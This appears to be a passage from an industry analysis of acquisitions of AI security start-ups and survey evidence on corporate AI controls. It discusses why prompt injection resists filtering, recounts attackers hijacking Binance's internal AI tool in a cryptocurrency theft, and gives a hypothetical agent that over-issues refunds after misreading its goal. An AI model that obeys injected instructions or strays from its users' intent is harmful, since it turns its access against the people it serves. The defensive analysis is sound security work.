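Forrester used the press figure of about $250 million for SentinelOne. Replacing that and the other estimates with the companies' own figures, where they exist, lowers the total to roughly $2.3 billion. About $900 million of this is still estimated, more than half of it for Cisco.

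That is a small sum for the industry. In July 2025, eight days after completing the Protect AI deal, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy CyberArk, whose products control who and what can use a company's most powerful accounts. Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-Q* gives CyberArk's equity value as about $25 billion, more than ten times the total for all eight AI security start-ups.

Palo Alto Networks also presented its purchase of CyberArk as an AI deal. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, wrote to shareholders that CyberArk's products would be crucial for managing AI agents' permissions. Most of the $25 billion must be for CyberArk's existing business of protecting administrators' and machines' accounts, so not all of it counts as spending on AI security. Still, Arora's reasoning fits the retailer's chatbot, where the main fix was to restrict one account. If agents make that kind of control more valuable,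 some of the most important spending on AI security will go to products that don't inspect prompts and don't appear on any list of AI security deals.

### Later deals

The buying continued and spread to other kinds of company. Cato bought Aim in the same months as the deals in the table, adding control of employees' AI use to its cloud networking and security service. Zscaler, which sells a similar service, then bought SPLX, a specialist in AI red teaming. SailPoint, whose software manages employees' access rights, bought Entro, which tracks the accounts and passwords used by software, including AI agents. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, a widely used open-source tool for attacking and testing AI applications, differs from the others because OpenAI makes models. It can use what the tool finds to retrain a model, whereas a security vendor can only put a filter around it. But companies also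 use such tools to compare models from different developers, and OpenAI, one of those developers, now owns the test. It could decide which attacks to add first, or learn where customers' applications are weak if they share their results. Because the code is open, outsiders can check the tests and run them on their own machines, which reduces the problem as long as OpenAI keeps the public version up to date. Security vendors such as F5 and Palo Alto Networks also have a conflict of interest, because they sell both the tests that find weaknesses and the guardrails meant to cover them, but they have less reason to care whose model a customer chooses.

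## What do the deals show about how companies handle generative-AI risk?

The deals show what security vendors expected to sell, which is weak evidence of how their customers handle generative-AI risk. A vendor can buy a start-up before most customers have asked for its product, or because a rival has just bought one. Spending, surveys and incidents are better evidence, and they suggest that many companies adopted generative AI before they had controls for it.

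### What companies spend and do

Vendors seem to have bought ahead of demand. Gartner expects spending on securing AI to grow by 83% in 2026, to $2.8 billion, which implies about $1.55 billion in 2025. Forrester's prices for the eight start-ups on its list add up to about $2.6 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion using the companies' own figures where they exist. Either total is more than the implied 2025 spending. News in the Channel's *Rising threats* reports that Gartner forecast about $240 billion in spending on all information security in 2026, so securing AI would make up about 1.2% of it.

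The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The survey is from DSIT and the Home Office, two UK government departments that sell no security products. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, rising to 45% of those with 250 or more employees. Ipsos put its questions about AI security practices only to the 31% of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it.

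The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out a yearly study of data breaches that IBM sponsors and analyses (IBM, 2026). The latest edition covers 602 organisations around the world that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sells controls, so it gains from findings that companies lack them. Its article on the results, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), ends with an advertisement for its data security product Guardium.

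| Finding | Share | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have security practices for AI risks | 24% | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | DSIT and the Home Office |
| Plan such practices within 12 months | 38% | Same | DSIT and the Home Office |
| Have no such plans | 31% | Same | DSIT and the Home Office |
| Use access controls on AI models and data | 40% | Organisations that had a breach | IBM |
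| Plan to buy AI security and governance tools after the breach | Over half | Same | IBM |

The 24% figure probably understates how prepared UK businesses are, because it includes businesses that are only considering AI and have little to control yet. But even if every business with such practices already used AI, only about 35% of AI users would have them. Fewer will have bought a guardrail, since a written rule can count as a practice.

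The survey describes British business in general better than it describes SentinelOne's customers, because most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees. It also misses much shadow AI, because the person in charge of security answered for the organisation and may not know who is using ChatGPT. Some of the 45% of businesses that called AI irrelevant to them probably have employees who use it.

IBM's sample can't be used to estimate how common breaches are, since every organisation in it had one. Within the sample, more than 20% reported a breach of AI models or applications, up from 13% in the previous edition (IBM (2025)). Of those that did, 92% lacked proper AI access controls. Missing controls were also common across the whole sample, where 60% didn't report using them. If the two measures are comparable, about half of the organisations without an AI breach also lacked such controls.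 The difference between 92% and about half is large, but it doesn't prove that missing controls cause AI breaches, since a company may judge its controls more harshly after a breach. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* similarly warns that the study's cost figures show associations, not causes.

Shadow AI (employees' use of unapproved AI tools) played some part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). More than two-thirds of the organisations covered had no governance process to limit it. The share of incidents involving shadow AI would rise as more employees used unapproved tools, even if the tools caused no more harm than before.

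In the original study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach. In a follow-up in May 2026, which 456 of the 602 organisations answered, IBM found that 85% planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyberattack. A company worried about attackers with better AI may well spend the money on fixing its software faster or on AI for security, neither of which would help the start-ups that SentinelOne and its rivals bought.

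### Alternatives to watching and filtering

The products in these deals suit an employer that wants to permit AI, monitor how people use it, filter what goes in and out, and add the controls to an existing contract. A company can also ban AI tools, limit what they can access, or rely on policy and training.

A ban is simple, and it would keep the insurer's claims handler from pasting a customer's letter into ChatGPT on a work computer. But the insurer would lose any time the tool would have saved, and the handler may use a personal phone instead. Bans work better when staff have an approved alternative. One charity told the UK survey's interviewers that it had chosen a closed AI tool for its team to keep control of the data.

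Limiting access best fits the evidence on what causes AI breaches. In IBM's study, the most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI (27%). A prompt filter can't close an open storage folder. AI-SPM can find the folder, but somebody still has to close it and work out who should have had access, which can be slow. Gartner predicts that a third of IT work through 2030 will go into cleaning up poorly secured and disorganised data so that companies can use AI safely. That workload gives security teams a clear reason to buy a filter first.

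Policy and training cost less, but they depend on busy staff remembering the rules. Small companies also have little of either to build on. Only 19% of all UK businesses had given staff any cyber security training in the previous year, compared with 84% of large ones.

Forrester advises companies to start with discovery, by finding out which AI applications, users, models and data they have and how these connect. It also warns them not to rely solely on technology, and recommends that security teams agree on rules with developers, data scientists and compliance staff. Starting with discovery makes sense because a company that buys a filter first has to write rules for work it doesn't yet understand. If the insurer discovers that half its claims handlers use ChatGPT for letters, it can give them an approved tool, explain what information to leave out, and use a filter to catch mistakes.

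### Does filtering work?

Accidents are easier to filter than attacks because the claims handler isn't trying to defeat the filter, while an attacker will keep rewording the letter until it gets through.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on the subject, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a sceptical assessment by David C of defences against prompt injection. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database then never treats as a command.

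A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the outside text as data, which makes an attack harder, but the label is only more text for the model to interpret.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that no product can remove the risk, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it and to prefer vendors that understand how their products reduce the risk. By that standard, buyers should ask for test results when SentinelOne promises to prevent prompt injection or CrowdStrike claims "up to 99% efficacy". David C is especially doubtful about filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Independent researchers have repeatedly found that defences that do well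 against known attacks do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

The assessment favours using ordinary code to limit what a system can do, regardless of the model's output. For example, it recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. The retailer's chatbot could then look up only the signed-in visitor's orders, and a coding assistant reading a stranger's bug report would have no access to the project's passwords. However, an assistant that reads outside email could no longer act freely on what it read. If a company can accept neither the restriction nor the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

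Runtime products can still help. David C also recommends logging prompts, responses and tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can reveal them. Vendors can fairly argue that layers of protection reduce harm even if they don't eliminate it. Tenable, which bought the start-up Apex, takes much the same position in its *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, describing prompt injection as a risk that has no simple patch and has to be managed continuously.

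Layers of defense help more when they don't fail on the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated, but they could still miss 10% if the same wording got past both. A filter and a restricted account are a better pair, because wording that gets past the filter doesn't change the account's permissions.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

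According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they put a second engineer through a fake job interview that ended with a coding test containing malware. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the engineer downloaded the malware onto a work computer, where the endpoint security tools failed to detect it.

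On 20 October the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' machines. They found a token, a digital pass for deploying software, on one of them. Nine days later they used the stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers, and emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element of the Binance hack. The fake recruiter, malicious file and overly broad deployment permission were all familiar.

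Of the four jobs that AI security products do, discovery looks the most relevant. An AI-SPM product might have listed the tool and shown a path from an ordinary engineer's computer, through the tool, to the wallet developers' machines. This would have helped only if the product covered Binance's internal software and someone acted on the warning. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it saw access as part of the problem. Red teamers might also have found this path if they had started by assuming that an attacker controlled one employee's computer.

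A runtime guardrail might have detected the tool accessing colleagues' machines, but the requests came from a real employee's computer and may have looked like normal work. A model scanner would probably have found nothing, since neither account mentions a malicious model file. This is partly guesswork, because Muncaster's detailed account doesn't explain how the tool gave the attackers control.

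Much of the attack also lay outside AI security. Segal's main advice is to run strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Narrower deployment permissions might also have limited the damage.

### Protecting a model's use and changing its behaviour

Neither account suggests that Binance's AI tool malfunctioned. It may have worked as designed, but for the wrong person. AI security products address that kind of problem, but not alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer and users intend.

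Suppose the retailer's chatbot tells a customer that the shop refunds worn shoes after two years, when the shop has no such policy. A guardrail that looks for leaks and attacks would let the answer through, because the answer contains no personal data, the customer hasn't attacked anything, and the chatbot has used no forbidden tool.

Mistakes by AI agents can do more harm because agents act on them. *The AI security market is entering a new phase*, an article by the consultancy Wavestone, warns that an agent can stray far from what its user wanted after a misreading or a planning error. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds might approve one for every complaint. A guardrail could cap each refund at $100 if someone had thought to write that rule, but the agent would still grant refunds too readily and could issue a thousand of $99 each.

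Correcting a model's tendency to behave badly usually means training it further, which is mostly its developer's work. A customer can rewrite the agent's instructions or choose another model. Red teaming comes closest to addressing the tendency, because it can reveal bad behaviour before release, but it doesn't correct that behaviour.

### One vendor or several

Consolidation makes AI security products easier to buy. Forrester tells security chiefs that model scanning, prompt filtering and data loss prevention for AI will arrive in platforms they already use, so they won't have to assemble separate products. Without this, a small security team might have no guardrails at all.

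A specialist product may still be better. Wavestone finds cloud providers' built-in tools easier to deploy and often good enough for standard uses, but it credits specialists with more technical depth and prefers them for detecting attacks on AI systems. Customers still had plenty of specialists to choose from in 2025. Wavestone's list grew from 88 products to 94 despite five acquisitions, although Wavestone had made that count before most of the deals in this wave.

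The main drawback is dependence on one vendor. If the same company protects the laptops, the cloud and the prompts, one faulty update or one stolen administrator account can affect all three. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed millions of Windows computers. A customer that relies on one vendor for more of its security has more to lose from such a failure and less bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

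Testing may suffer as well. A customer that buys both its guardrails and its red teaming from one company, such as F5 or Palo Alto Networks, has no outside check unless it hires a separate tester, which many won't think to do. In the UK survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. But an established name is a poor guide to a guardrail that belonged to a start-up a year earlier. Large businesses were more careful, with 69% considering security to a large extent.

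Forrester suggests asking vendors which features are available now, which are planned, and whether AI security costs extra. Bundling also makes adoption harder to measure, because a customer can receive a guardrail as part of a larger contract and never switch it on. Surveys of what companies do will therefore remain more informative than vendors' customer counts. If DSIT and the Home Office repeat their question, their next survey should show how many of the 38% that planned to adopt AI security practices within a year did so.
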